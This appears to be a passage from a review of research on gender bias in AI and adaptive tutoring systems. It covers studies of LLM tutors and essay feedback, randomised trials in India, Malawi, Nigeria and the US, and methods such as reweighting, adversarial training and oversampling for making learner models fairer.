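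The tutors' prompts also described students by first language, immigration background or family income. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration cues produced larger gaps than gender and income cues. The average gap for first language (0.120) clearly supports this, as do the extreme cases, such as DeepSeek's gap of 0.281 between native and non-native English speakers in physics. But the average gap for immigration (0.097) is slightly smaller than the one for income (0.102). Gender has the smallest average gap, 0.084. DeepSeek had the smallest gender gap and the largest language gap, so a good result on gender is no evidence that a tutor is fair to other groups.

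### Explanations for "female" and "male" students

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations rather than conversations. A model received one fact about a student, such as "female", and either chose among versions of a text at different levels of difficulty or wrote an explanation. Sex and gender, along with race and ethnicity, produced the least bias of the characteristics tested.

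The direction of the difference depended on the model. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave "female" students easier versions than "male" students. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B generally reversed common stereotypes when choosing texts. Either pattern could leave students with work at the wrong level. The main results are normalised scores, so they show the direction of a difference better than its size in a classroom. The prompt also asked for the best explanation for the student's "experience and prior knowledge", but gave the model only the label to infer them from.

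Commercial tutors add their own instructions and safeguards to the underlying model, so they could behave differently from the model alone. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of product in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. Zhao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of demographic bias in deployed tutors, without singling out gender.

### Feedback on the same essay

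Tan and colleagues gave four models 600 essays by eighth-graders and asked for feedback, with and without a description of the student. The feedback contained more words such as "love", "empathy" and "feel" when the prompt included "The student is female", and more words such as "explain", "specific" and "data" when it described the student as male. Feedback from GPT-3.5 included a suggestion that one writer discuss how community service could benefit "girls like us".

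The shift was small on average. The 20 words most typical of feedback to girls made up 6.1% of the relevant words when the prompt gave no description. The female label raised that share by 0.58 percentage points and the male label lowered it by 0.35, so the two labels differed by about nine in every thousand relevant words. Of the eight descriptions that Tan and colleagues analysed this way, "female" had the smallest effect; "unmotivated" raised the share of its own typical words by 4.26 points. Because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback they measured, the figure for gender is probably somewhat too high. Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects.

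In one experiment in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) swapped gendered words in essays, such as "he" and "she", and measured how much the meaning of the feedback from six models changed. To compare meanings, they converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. Changing male words to female ones in 300 essays shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse swap in another 300 made no clear difference.

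Du and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetric gender bias. But both experiments compare feedback on a male and a female version of the same essay, and the distance between two texts is the same in both directions. The asymmetry must therefore come from the essays or chance. For instance, some essays were about the Seagoing Cowboys, and the swap produced "Seagoing Cowgirls", which a model might treat as an error or a different topic.

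In a second experiment, the prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Feedback for John and Emily differed strongly with Llama 3 8B, moderately with GPT-4o mini and slightly with GPT-5 mini. The other three models (DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro) showed no detectable difference. Because the prompts varied gender and type of school together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback that addresses the writer by name would also differ between John and Emily even if the advice were identical.

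The two studies had different results on whether girls get more directive feedback. Du and colleagues found more commands for girls and more optional suggestions for boys, but the difference was small in their word counts for GPT-4o mini, which used 28.0 supportive expressions per 100 words for boys, 27.1 for girls, and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender the prompt left open. Tan and colleagues found that "consider" and "may" were more typical of feedback to girls, and "try" of feedback to boys. The evidence that models use a more personal tone with girls is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give girls less freedom.

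### From simulated conversations to real students

Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student partly to avoid exposing children to biased teaching. Keeping the student constant also makes it easier to attribute a difference to the tutor. But it removes differences in student behaviour, which might be where gender matters most. A tutor that reveals the answer to anyone who asks three times would pass a test with identical simulated students, but it would give away more answers to boys in a class where boys asked more persistently.

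The tests can also exaggerate the problem, because a model told only that a student is female has little else to adapt to. Weissburg and colleagues note that a real tutor would gradually learn about a student's earlier work, which might correct a poor first guess but could also delay suitable teaching.

A simulated student doesn't take a test a week later, lose confidence or stop using the software. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such students differ from real ones in their errors, persistence and requests for help. Nobody knows how much an r of 0.2 in scaffolding would lower a child's marks, and only trials with real students can show whether it lowers them at all.

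### When different treatment is suitable

Weissburg and colleagues do not settle where accommodation ends and stereotyping begins. Tan and colleagues argue that adapting to a student's identity is not wrong in itself, but that developers should state their teaching approach explicitly so that others can judge it.

One test is whether the label adds anything useful to what the student has written or done. Knowing that a student is new to English can justify simpler wording in a physics problem, so part of the language gap in *EduFair-Bench* may be sensible adaptation. Knowing a student's gender rarely justifies a change so directly. In Decimal Point, boys' and girls' error counts overlapped so heavily that a tutor would do better to count each student's errors than to assume a boy is careless.

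Whether a gender difference in tutoring is justified also depends on the type of behaviour. A gentler tone or a different example could help some students, and a trial might find that it helps one gender more. The older finding that girls and boys benefited from different kinds of hint could justify offering both kinds and tracking which works for each student. A difference in how well the tutor recognises mistakes is much harder to defend, because any student who has misunderstood a physics problem needs the tutor to detect the error.

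## Learning gains of girls and boys who used adaptive tutors

The best evidence on whether an adaptive tutor changes the gap between girls and boys comes from a trial of Mindspark, a program for mathematics and Hindi, in 80 Indian government schools. Girls' and boys' scores rose by about the same amount, so the software did little to change the gap. A tablet program in Malawi and a language-model tutor in Nigeria may have helped girls more than boys. But the Malawi program hardly adapted to the individual child, and the Nigerian students worked in pairs at a shared computer.

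### Why a trial needs a comparison group and an interaction test

Gender gaps also change without tutoring software. In the year after TIMSS 2023, Swedish girls gained more than boys in mathematics from ordinary lessons. Girls also gained more than boys in several studies of Decimal Point, but they might have done so with any teaching.

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the tutor. The tutor's effect on girls is the difference in gains between girls who used it and girls who did not, and likewise for boys. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the change in the gap that the tutor caused. Statisticians call this the interaction between treatment and gender:

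interaction = (girls with tutor − girls without) − (boys with tutor − boys without)

A positive interaction narrows the gap if girls started behind and widens it if they started ahead.

*Interactive apps prevent gender discrepancies in early‐grade mathematics in a low‐income country* (Pitchford, Chigeda and Hubber, 2019) compared children in Malawi who learned mathematics partly from a tablet with children who had only ordinary lessons. The table gives their average gains over 14 months, in percentage points on a standard test.

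| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with the tablet program | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Gain with ordinary lessons | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| Effect of the program | 2.9 | 9.0 |

The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 13.6 points for the effect on girls and −3.2 to 9.0 for the effect on boys. The effect is statistically significant for girls but not for boys. However, the boys' interval includes the girls' estimate of 9.0, so these results do not establish that the program works only for girls.

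The program's estimated effects on the two groups differ by 9.0 − 2.9 = 6.1 points (confidence interval −1.6 to 13.7, p = 0.12). If the program helped both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight.

Pitchford and colleagues conclude from two other tests that the program prevents a gender gap. Among children with ordinary lessons, boys gained significantly more than girls (p = 0.042), but only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed value is 0.083. Among children with tablets, the difference between boys and girls was not significant (p = 0.72). Neither test measures whether the gender gap differed between the two groups.

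The researchers attribute the non-significant interaction to the small number of children left at the end of the study. They are probably right that the test was weak, so the result does not show whether the software reduced the gap. Imagine Worldwide (2024), a non-profit that runs tablet programs, nevertheless writes in a research summary that it did.

Interactions are hard to detect because they compare four averages instead of two. If N students divide equally among the four groups and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

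overall effect: 2σ/√N

interaction: 4σ/√N

Detecting a difference between a tutor's effects on girls and boys takes four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A simple trial needs about 800 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. It needs about 3,100 students to detect a difference of 0.2 between the effects on girls and boys, and about 12,500 to detect a difference of 0.1. Adjusting for starting scores lowers these numbers, while assigning whole schools to the tutor can raise them.

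### AnimalWatch and Wayang Outpost

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts began designing tutors around gender differences about 25 years ago. Their arithmetic tutor AnimalWatch set word problems about endangered animals. They found that girls and boys benefited from different kinds of hints. The team also matched hints to each student's level of cognitive development, which Woolf and colleagues report improved learning. For example, students at a lower level learned more when they could handle concrete objects on the screen. Animation improved learning by as much as 25% compared with a version without it.

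The team's next tutor, Wayang Outpost, taught the kind of geometry that appears in American standardised tests. A student chose one of four or five answers and could ask for hints. The program kept a model of the student's skills and another of their effort, which it estimated mainly from the time between actions.

The researchers then added learning companions named Jane and Jake, animated characters who behaved like classmates. They had about 50 spoken messages, mostly on effort. If a student got a problem right without trying, the character might say that it had been too easy. After a wrong answer, it might suggest thinking about a different strategy. The characters also praised students who had worked hard but got the answer wrong. They responded to students' effort rather than their emotions, and made gestures of excitement or confidence at random moments.

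#### The experiment with Jane and Jake

*Gender Matters* (Arroyo, Woolf and colleagues) tested the companions with 108 students in grades 9 and 10 at two public high schools. Two thirds got Jane or Jake at random, and one third got no companion. All of them used Wayang Outpost for three days instead of their mathematics class.

Girls and boys started with similar mathematics scores, 47% for girls and 50% for boys. But girls were less confident in solving problems, rating their confidence at 3.1 on a six-point scale compared with 3.8 for boys, and they reported more frustration. High-achieving girls were about as confident as low-achieving boys.

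The table shows whether the companions affected girls and boys differently.

| Outcome | Result with a companion | Interaction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the tutor | Higher for girls, lower for boys | p = 0.002 |
| Quick guessing | Less by girls, more by boys | p = 0.003 |
| Excitement while using the tutor | Girls no longer less excited than boys | p = 0.02 |
| Confidence | Higher overall | Not significant |
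| Frustration | Lower overall with Jane | Not significant |
| Mathematics learned | No effect | Not significant |

The effects on guessing and on students' opinion of the tutor are the most convincing. Both would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing about ten outcomes, and the interaction accounts for roughly 8% of the remaining variation in guessing and 10% in opinion. The result for excitement is weaker because its test uses about 200 observations from 108 students, apparently treating several reports from the same student as independent.

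Arroyo and colleagues argue that girls benefited more on confidence and frustration, citing results that were more strongly significant among girls alone. This is the same mistake as in the Malawi example. Their interaction tests found no reliable difference between girls and boys in how much they benefited on either outcome.

Students learned some mathematics over the three days, but those with a companion learned no more than those without. Every student used Wayang Outpost, so the experiment can't show whether the tutor itself changed any gap between girls and boys.

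#### Four studies together

*Gender Differences in the Use and Benefit of Advanced Learning Technologies*, the team's 2013 paper on four studies, reports that girls were more willing than boys to use help and also tended to benefit more from the software, especially with companions. Girls behaved most productively with female companions. Boys did best without a companion and had their worst emotional and cognitive results with the female one. The paper concludes that tutors should probably respond differently to girls and boys.

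The experiment with Jane and Jake only partly fits this pattern. Students who worked with Jane ended up liking mathematics more and rating their ability higher, with no detectable difference between girls and boys. Students muted Jake twice as often as Jane, so many of those assigned to Jake effectively had no companion for part of the time.

Gender may also be a poor basis for deciding who gets a companion. Arroyo and colleagues mention related work in which low-achieving students of both genders benefited and only high-achieving boys clearly did not, but they had too few students to test combinations of gender and achievement themselves. A mute button lets each student decide, whereas a rule based on gender would take the companion away from low-achieving boys who might benefit.

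### Mindspark in India

Mindspark tests each student at the start of the school year and sets work at the level the student has reached. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports that the average eighth-grader was working at about fourth-grade level in mathematics, and that eighth-graders ranged from second- to eighth-grade level. A teacher following the textbook can't teach all of them at their own level.

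Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian first tested the program in a trial published in 2019. They offered places at after-school centres to 314 of the students who had volunteered. After four and a half months, these students were ahead of the comparison group by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. However, all the students had chosen to apply, and those offered places got extra lessons as well as the software.

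In the later trial, Muralidharan and Singh randomly assigned 40 government schools in Rajasthan to use Mindspark and 40 to continue as usual. The program ran during the school day and replaced between a quarter and a half of the lessons in each subject. About 6,500 students in grades 1 to 8 took part in the Mindspark schools. After 18 months, they scored 0.22 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in Hindi than students in the other schools, on tests the researchers designed independently of the software.

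Muralidharan and Singh also tested the interaction with gender. All figures in the table are in standard deviations, and the intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Subject and time | Effect on boys | Girls' effect minus boys' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first year | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Hindi, first year | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| Mathematics, 18 months | 0.23 | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
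| Hindi, 18 months | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

In mathematics, these intervals practically rule out that girls gained 0.1 more than boys from Mindspark, but they are compatible with a small disadvantage for girls, such as the one that a shared learning rate could produce in the simulated fractions practice.

In Hindi, girls in the comparison schools finished 0.13 standard deviations ahead of boys who had started at the same level. Girls' lead grew by about as much in the Mindspark schools. Without the comparison schools, researchers could have mistakenly credited the software with that growth.

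About a third of the students missed the later tests, but the share was almost the same in both groups of schools. The choice of test affected the results more than these absences did. Mindspark had no significant effect in either subject on official school exams, which cover grade-level material. Much of what students learned was below that level. The gap between girls' and boys' exam grades could therefore stay the same even if the software had changed the gap in their basic skills.

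### Tablets in Malawi

The program in Malawi, made by the British non-profit onebillion, has 28 mathematics topics in a fixed order, from sorting and counting to fractions and measurement. Each child wears headphones and follows a female on-screen teacher who speaks Chichewa, the language of instruction. The child can replay the instructions, works at their own pace and takes a quiz at the end of each topic. Children work individually, but Pitchford and colleagues describe no learner model that chooses different tasks for different children.

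The 6.1-point interaction is even less certain than its interval reflects. The education ministry chose the seven schools that got tablets, and the researchers picked seven similar ones for comparison, so schools were not assigned at random. The analysis also treated children as independent, although those at the same school shared teachers and conditions. Of 608 first-graders tested at the start, 58% were not in school for the final test. The rate was 64% for boys and 52% for girls, so the remaining boys may have been a more select group than the remaining girls.

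At the start of the trial, first-grade boys scored 9.2% in mathematics and girls 9.0%, so the researchers were asking whether a gap would appear. Among second-graders tested before any school had tablets, boys led by 3.0 points. Girls in the trial's comparison group fell behind by 5.1 points, more than that earlier lead would predict. If girls usually fall behind by closer to 3 points, the program's apparent extra benefit for them shrinks from 6.1 points to less than 4.

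Children with tablets used them for an average of only 8.9 hours in 14 months, because schools had too few devices and learning rooms opened late. Pitchford and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial with 283 children, in which eight weeks with the program raised scores on a mathematics curriculum test by 0.75 standard deviations. Children who used the same tablets for drawing and design showed no such gain, so the novelty of the device did not explain the gain. Girls using the mathematics program learned as much as boys.

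#### Reading

The team also tested a reading program from the same developer, this time with random assignment. Of 360 children in grades 1 to 3 at two schools, half spent an hour a day on the tablet for 14 weeks. This replaced some of their ordinary lessons in reading and other subjects.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with the reading program | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Gain with ordinary lessons | 4.3 | 5.1 |
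| Effect of the program | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The program's estimated effect was 1.5 points larger for girls than for boys, with an interval of about −3.8 to 6.9 (interaction p = 0.58). Girls started ahead in reading, so a real difference in this direction would widen the gap. The program helped both groups, but this trial is too small to show whether it helped them equally.

### A language-model tutor in Nigeria

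*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told all students in that year at nine public schools in Benin City about the program. About half signed up, and a lottery decided which of those students took part.

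Twelve 90-minute sessions took place after school over six weeks. Students worked in pairs at one computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a curriculum topic, and they talked freely with the model while the teacher walked round to keep them on task. The prompts included instructions for the model to act as a tutor, adjust to the student's level and avoid simply giving answers. Any adjustment was based on the conversation, and because two students shared it, each student's knowledge was hard to infer.

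Students who won a place, including those who often missed sessions, scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did.

De Simone and colleagues report that the program had a stronger effect on girls, who had started behind, so it narrowed the gender gap in English among these students. It also widened two other gaps, because students with better earlier results and those from better-off families gained more than their classmates.

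The result is encouraging, but the trial had nine schools and Mindspark's had 80, so its estimate of a gender difference is bound to be less precise. The students had also volunteered for extra lessons. If joining took more determination for girls than for boys, perhaps because girls had more work to do at home, the girls in the trial would have been unusually motivated.

### Tutor trials published in 2026

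Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large public university in the United States. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, identifies the university as the University of Maryland and reports that Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it.

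Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90. The researchers suggest that the assistant displaced activities students would otherwise have done. Their abstract reports larger losses in grades among students who were the first in their family to attend university, but it gives no results by gender, so the average loss could have been larger for either women or men.

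The trial is large enough to usefully compare the effects on women and men. If half the students were women, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations between the two effects, and a higher chance after adjusting for earlier grades. The small number of professors would matter less for this comparison than for the overall effect, because women and men sit in the same classes and a good or bad instructor affects both.

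Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona used in 2025–26. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay singles out English learners and students with disabilities as well served. Motivated students may have both practised more and learned more, which weakens the main result. This would also weaken a comparison of girls and boys in these data, since motivation could differ by gender.

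### Possible reasons for a narrower gap

If girls did gain more in Malawi and Nigeria, adaptation to individual learners is only one possible reason. The table compares the conditions in the three field trials.

| | Mindspark, 80 schools | Malawi, mathematics | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the student | Yes, by level | Pace only | Through a shared conversation |
| Lesson time | 6% more in primary grades, 25% more in middle grades | Partly replaced lessons | Up to 18 extra hours |
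| Privacy | One student per computer, or two | Own tablet and headphones | Two students per computer |
| Girls gained more | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Adaptation would narrow a gender gap if ordinary lessons suited one group's level worse than the other's. Mindspark, the program that adapted most systematically to each student's level, left the gap unchanged. Its adaptation seems to have worked, since the weakest students improved most on easy questions in both subjects, and the strongest improved most on hard questions in mathematics. But girls and boys are spread across all these levels, so teaching each student at the right level does not necessarily favour either gender.

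Extra practice could explain the Nigerian result, because the comparison students had no after-school sessions. Eighteen hours with a teacher and a good textbook might also have helped girls more than boys, especially girls with little time to study at home. Muralidharan and Singh checked the role of time in Mindspark's effects. In classes where total lesson time in the subject had not increased, the effects were 0.21 in mathematics and 0.18 in Hindi, nearly the same as in the full sample. They did not split this result by gender.

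Attendance could have a similar effect. In Nigeria, each additional day attended was associated with a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. If girls attended two more of the twelve sessions than boys, that alone would give them an advantage of about 0.06. Mindspark recorded how long each student worked, and ten more hours of mathematics were associated with a gain of 0.07. Comparing these records for girls and boys would show whether equal gains came from equal use.

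Privacy might help students who fear looking foolish in front of others. Pitchford and colleagues suggest that whole-class teaching may reinforce social biases that individual work avoids. This fits the Malawian program, where children wore headphones and could make mistakes unseen. The Nigerian girls, however, gained more while sharing a screen with another student. Talking to a computer with one partner may still be easier than speaking up in class, but none of these trials measured embarrassment or compared private with public use. The female teacher on screen in the Malawian program could have mattered as much as privacy, since girls in the Massachusetts studies worked most productively with female characters.

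**Lower starting scores** can make a group appear to benefit more, for two reasons. Students who scored badly partly through bad luck tend to improve on the next test whatever happens. A comparison group removes this effect, because it occurs there too. But a tutor may also really help weak starters more, and will then help whichever gender has more of them. Researchers can separate this from a gender effect by including both interactions in one model:

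final score = a + b × tutor + c × girl + d × start + e × (tutor × girl) + f × (tutor × start)

"Tutor" and "girl" are each 1 or 0, and "start" is the student's first score. If e is large without f but close to zero with f, starting scores explain the difference between girls and boys.

The three trials give this explanation little support. The Malawian girls did not start behind the boys. The Nigerian girls did, but students with higher starting scores gained more there, which should have put girls at a disadvantage. In the Mindspark trial, lower starting scores made no clear difference in mathematics after 18 months. In Hindi, students who started one standard deviation lower gained 0.07 standard deviations more. At that rate, a starting gap of 0.3 standard deviations between girls and boys would shrink by only 0.02.

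Three trials that differ in country, age, subject and software can't show which explanation is right. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) ran a randomised test of the individualised instruction in Mindspark because programs of this kind combine several components, which makes it hard to tell how much individualised instruction contributes. The same approach could answer the question about gender if researchers gave all students the same software, lesson time and privacy, and let the program adapt the work for a random half. The difference between the effects of adaptation on girls and boys would then show whether adaptation itself changes the gap.

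## Ways to make learner models fairer, and what they achieved

A developer who finds that a learner model is less accurate for girls or for boys can change the model's inputs, its training, or how the tutor uses the model's estimates. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with models that predict grades or dropout. Some changes narrowed a gender gap on one measure, but several also made the model less useful. None of these studies measured whether students then learned more.

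### Should the model know the student's gender?

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues argue in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that developers should use demographic data to check a model but not to make its predictions. They write about dropout models and mostly about race, but their reasons also apply to gender.

A teacher can act on a warning that a student has missed ten lessons, but not on one based on the student's gender. Including gender in the model can also reduce the weight given to absences if the two are correlated. A boy's risk score may then stay high after he starts attending again.

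Recorded outcomes may also contain prejudice. Baker and colleagues recall a 2013 conference paper whose model predicted course grades better once it included an unnamed demographic variable. After the talk, the researchers revealed that the variable was race. Students from a disadvantaged group got lower course grades than others with identical assignment grades and participation, so including race made the model more accurate by reproducing the instructors' bias.

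Predictions based on group membership are also inaccurate for atypical members. If few girls fail a course, a model that uses gender may underestimate the risk for a girl who is failing.

The main argument for including demographic data is that it makes predictions more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite two studies in which it did and three in which it made no difference or made predictions worse. Some researchers would include race even without a gain in accuracy, because leaving it out can hide the effects of discrimination. Baker and colleagues answer that a school leader who sees race listed as a risk factor may blame the students' culture instead of the school's practices.

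A follow-up in the same journal examined the question using four public sets of student records. Adding demographic data barely improved predictions once the models had information about students' earlier marks or activity. Demographic data still accounted for 8% to 32% of the total importance of the inputs in models that received it. The follow-up therefore also recommends leaving demographic data out in most cases.

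Leaving out demographic data did not make predictions equal across groups, because marks and activity carry some of the same information. In the Open University records, a model without demographic data predicted passes at almost the same rate for women and men (a ratio of 0.97), but the ratio between the least and most favoured levels of previous education was about 0.64. The gender gap was larger in the smallest data set, with 480 students, where one model's ratio was 0.71.

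Deleting gender can even make estimates less fair. If boys rush and slip more often than girls who know just as much, a model can use gender to discount boys' errors. Without that field, it will underestimate what boys know. Measuring the habit directly lets a model account for it without using gender. Time-augmented BKT does this with answer speed, and individualised models do it by learning each student's parameters.

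Developers also must decide how to handle features that are correlated with gender. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxies, which predict the outcome only through their link with the demographic group, from mediating variables, which predict it independently of that link. A student's choice of avatar might be a proxy, while skipping hints is more likely to be a mediating variable, and a teacher can act on it. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the feature still predicts the outcome when girls and boys are analyzed separately.

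#### Separate models for boys and girls

*Unbias me! Mitigating Algorithmic Bias for Less-studied Demographic Groups* (Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues, 2023) found that making more use of gender gave the fairest result. The study examined a German spelling platform where a model predicts, after each sentence, whether the student will quit the exercise. The original models used gender as an input, and their false positive rates for girls and boys differed by about 0.15 among students who had reached sentences 50 to 60.

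Deleting gender from the training data helped only a little. Training one model on boys and another on girls reduced the gender gap to 0.015 or less, and the two models were equally accurate. However, training separate models by parents' education made most gaps worse. An exercise starts with ten sentences and gets longer only when the student makes mistakes, so relatively few sessions last beyond fifty sentences. With so few long sessions, part of the original gender gap may be due to chance.

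#### Predicting, auditing and choosing teaching

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating prediction with auditing. A model that uses gender as a predictor changes its estimate for a student because she is a girl, whereas an auditor uses gender only to compare the model's errors between groups and can keep it in a separate file that the tutoring system does not access. Baker and colleagues' objections to prediction mostly do not apply to audits, which require gender data.

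Before choosing teaching by gender, for instance by giving learning companions only to girls, a developer would have to show in a trial that the teaching works better for one gender and that gender is a better guide than the student's own behaviour. Baker and colleagues consider a low-stakes version, in which a tutor ranks mathematics problems with different stories and lets the student choose. Even here, students tend to pick from the top of a list, so a small average difference in preference between genders could grow in the tutor's records until the tutor recommends problems by stereotype.

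### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves the model's inputs alone and changes how much each training example counts. For a student of gender g with outcome y, the weight is

w(g, y) ∝ P(g)P(y) / P(g, y)

The weight for each combination of gender and outcome is how common it would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

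The table shows the results of applying the formula to data on 649 students in a Portuguese language course. Lin and Stinar used this data set in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*.

| Group | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who passed | 281 | 0.95 | 267 |
| Women who failed | 102 | 1.14 | 116 |
| Men who passed | 171 | 1.08 | 185 |
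| Men who failed | 95 | 0.85 | 81 |

In the unweighted data, 73% of women and 64% of men passed. Weighting makes the pass rate 70% for both, so a model can no longer improve its predictions by inferring a student's gender.

Lin and Stinar tested reweighting and three other repairs on four sets of grades. The parity gap in the next table is the difference between the shares of women and men the model predicted would pass. Arrows go from the original model's result to the reweighted model's.

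| Course data | Students | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 714 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.63 → 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 649 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 395 | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Higher education | 145 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.60 |

The mathematics result is the most convincing because women's and men's real pass rates differed by only seven percentage points, and the original model had greatly exaggerated that difference. In Portuguese, real pass rates differed by nine points, the same as the original model's gap. Reweighting almost removed that gap, which counts as fairer under statistical parity but hides a real difference. The loss of accuracy in the higher-education data may be partly noise, since only 15 women in that data set passed.

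### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove gender from the model's internal values. A second network, the adversary, receives those values and tries to guess the student's gender. The two networks train together:

1. The learner model reads a student's record and predicts the next answer.
2. The adversary guesses the student's gender from the learner model's internal values.
3. The adversary adjusts its own weights to guess better.
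4. The learner model adjusts its weights to predict answers better and to make the adversary guess worse.

In step 4, the learner model minimises

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

A larger λ gives more weight to removing gender information and less to predicting accurately. If the method works, the adversary predicts gender no better than chance, while the model's predictions remain accurate.

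#### What happened to the gender gap in knowledge tracing

Dang and colleagues tried both methods on the four deep knowledge-tracing models in their audit. They aimed to reduce gender disparities on the Open University records, where the unmodified models were slightly less accurate for women. The table gives gender ABROCA, with overall AUC in brackets. Adversarial training used a λ of 1.

| Training | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
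|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.019 (0.839) |
| Reweighting | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) |
| Adversarial | 0.018 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) | 0.004 (0.711) |

Neither method reduced ABROCA without a large loss of accuracy. ABROCA appeared to improve in one case, but AKT's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.20) because the less accurate model's ROC curves were so noisy. With a λ of 0.1 or 0.3, AKT stayed accurate, but its ABROCA was still 0.018 or 0.017. The team did not test values between 0.3 and 1, where a useful setting might exist.

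Reweighting was unlikely to work here because it removes an association between gender and success, and there was almost none to remove. Women in the test data succeeded on 69.4% of assessments and men on 71.8%. With rates that close, every weight would lie between about 0.96 and 1.04, which would hardly change the training data. Reweighting also gives a model no better evidence for ranking one woman above another, which is what ABROCA measures.

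Stinar and colleagues had also found reweighting ineffective for BKT when they compared students by reading level. Dang and colleagues targeted income instead of gender on the Eedi dataset, and both fairness methods again left ABROCA practically unchanged.

#### An adversary at chance and a gap that remained

With a λ of 1, the adversary did no better than chance on any of the models. A faulty adversary would have given the same result, so the team also ran it with a λ of 0.1. At that setting, it guessed gender from DKT's internal values with about 62% accuracy. It still did no better than chance with AKT's values, so the check is less informative for that model.

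DKT, DKVMN and SAKT therefore remained less accurate for women even though the adversary could not detect gender in their internal values. We would expect this if encoding gender was not the cause. Suppose women's marks depend more than men's on something the records leave out, such as how much time they have for study in a given month. The model's internal values could then look the same for women and men but predict women's marks less well. Removing gender from those values would not supply the missing information. Dang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, that women's records may be noisier or less complete, but did not test it.

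A learner model can still encode gender even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. The model may have learned only to defeat that adversary, and a new classifier trained on the model's final internal values might still predict gender. Developers who use adversarial training for privacy need to run this second test, while those who want equal accuracy across genders need to measure accuracy directly.

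### Oversampling by behaviour

If a model is worse for one group because some habits are rare in its training data, showing it more examples of those habits might help. Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested this idea on two data sets. One came from a university course in linear algebra, in which 191 students watched videos and did quizzes before class. The other came from TugLet, the tug-of-war game, at two North American middle schools. (The paper gives the number of pupils as both 264 and 365.)

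In both cases, a neural network predicted which students needed help. Cock and colleagues judged fairness by the share of students needing help that the network missed. In TugLet, it missed 70% of the boys who needed help and 53% of the girls. In linear algebra, it missed 56% of the women and 43% of the men. Women made up only 35% of the linear algebra students, which might explain the gap there. But the TugLet data had nearly equal numbers of girls and boys, so a shortage of boys can't explain why the network missed a larger share of them.

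The team grouped students by behaviour, using clusters from earlier research. The six TugLet clusters separated, for example, pupils who tested team combinations systematically from those who went straight to predicting winners by trial and error. The five clusters for the linear algebra course were based on habits such as regular study and keeping up with the schedule. The team then duplicated the data of randomly chosen students from the smaller clusters until the training data was more balanced, and retrained the network. For comparison, they also oversampled by demographic group.

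| Training data | Gender gap in missed students, TugLet | Gender gap in missed students, linear algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Best demographic combination | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Behaviour clusters | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In TugLet, the best combination of demographics to balance was gender, school and need for help. In linear algebra, it was gender and country of schooling. Balancing gender alone in linear algebra narrowed the gender gap to 0.07 but widened the gap between countries from 0.16 to 0.26.

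Oversampling by behaviour thus did about as well on gender without using gender to build the training data. It did not noticeably reduce AUC in TugLet and improved it in linear algebra, but false alarms in linear algebra became less equal between women and men. Unnecessary help may do students little harm, as Cock and colleagues assume, but that depends on the kind of help.

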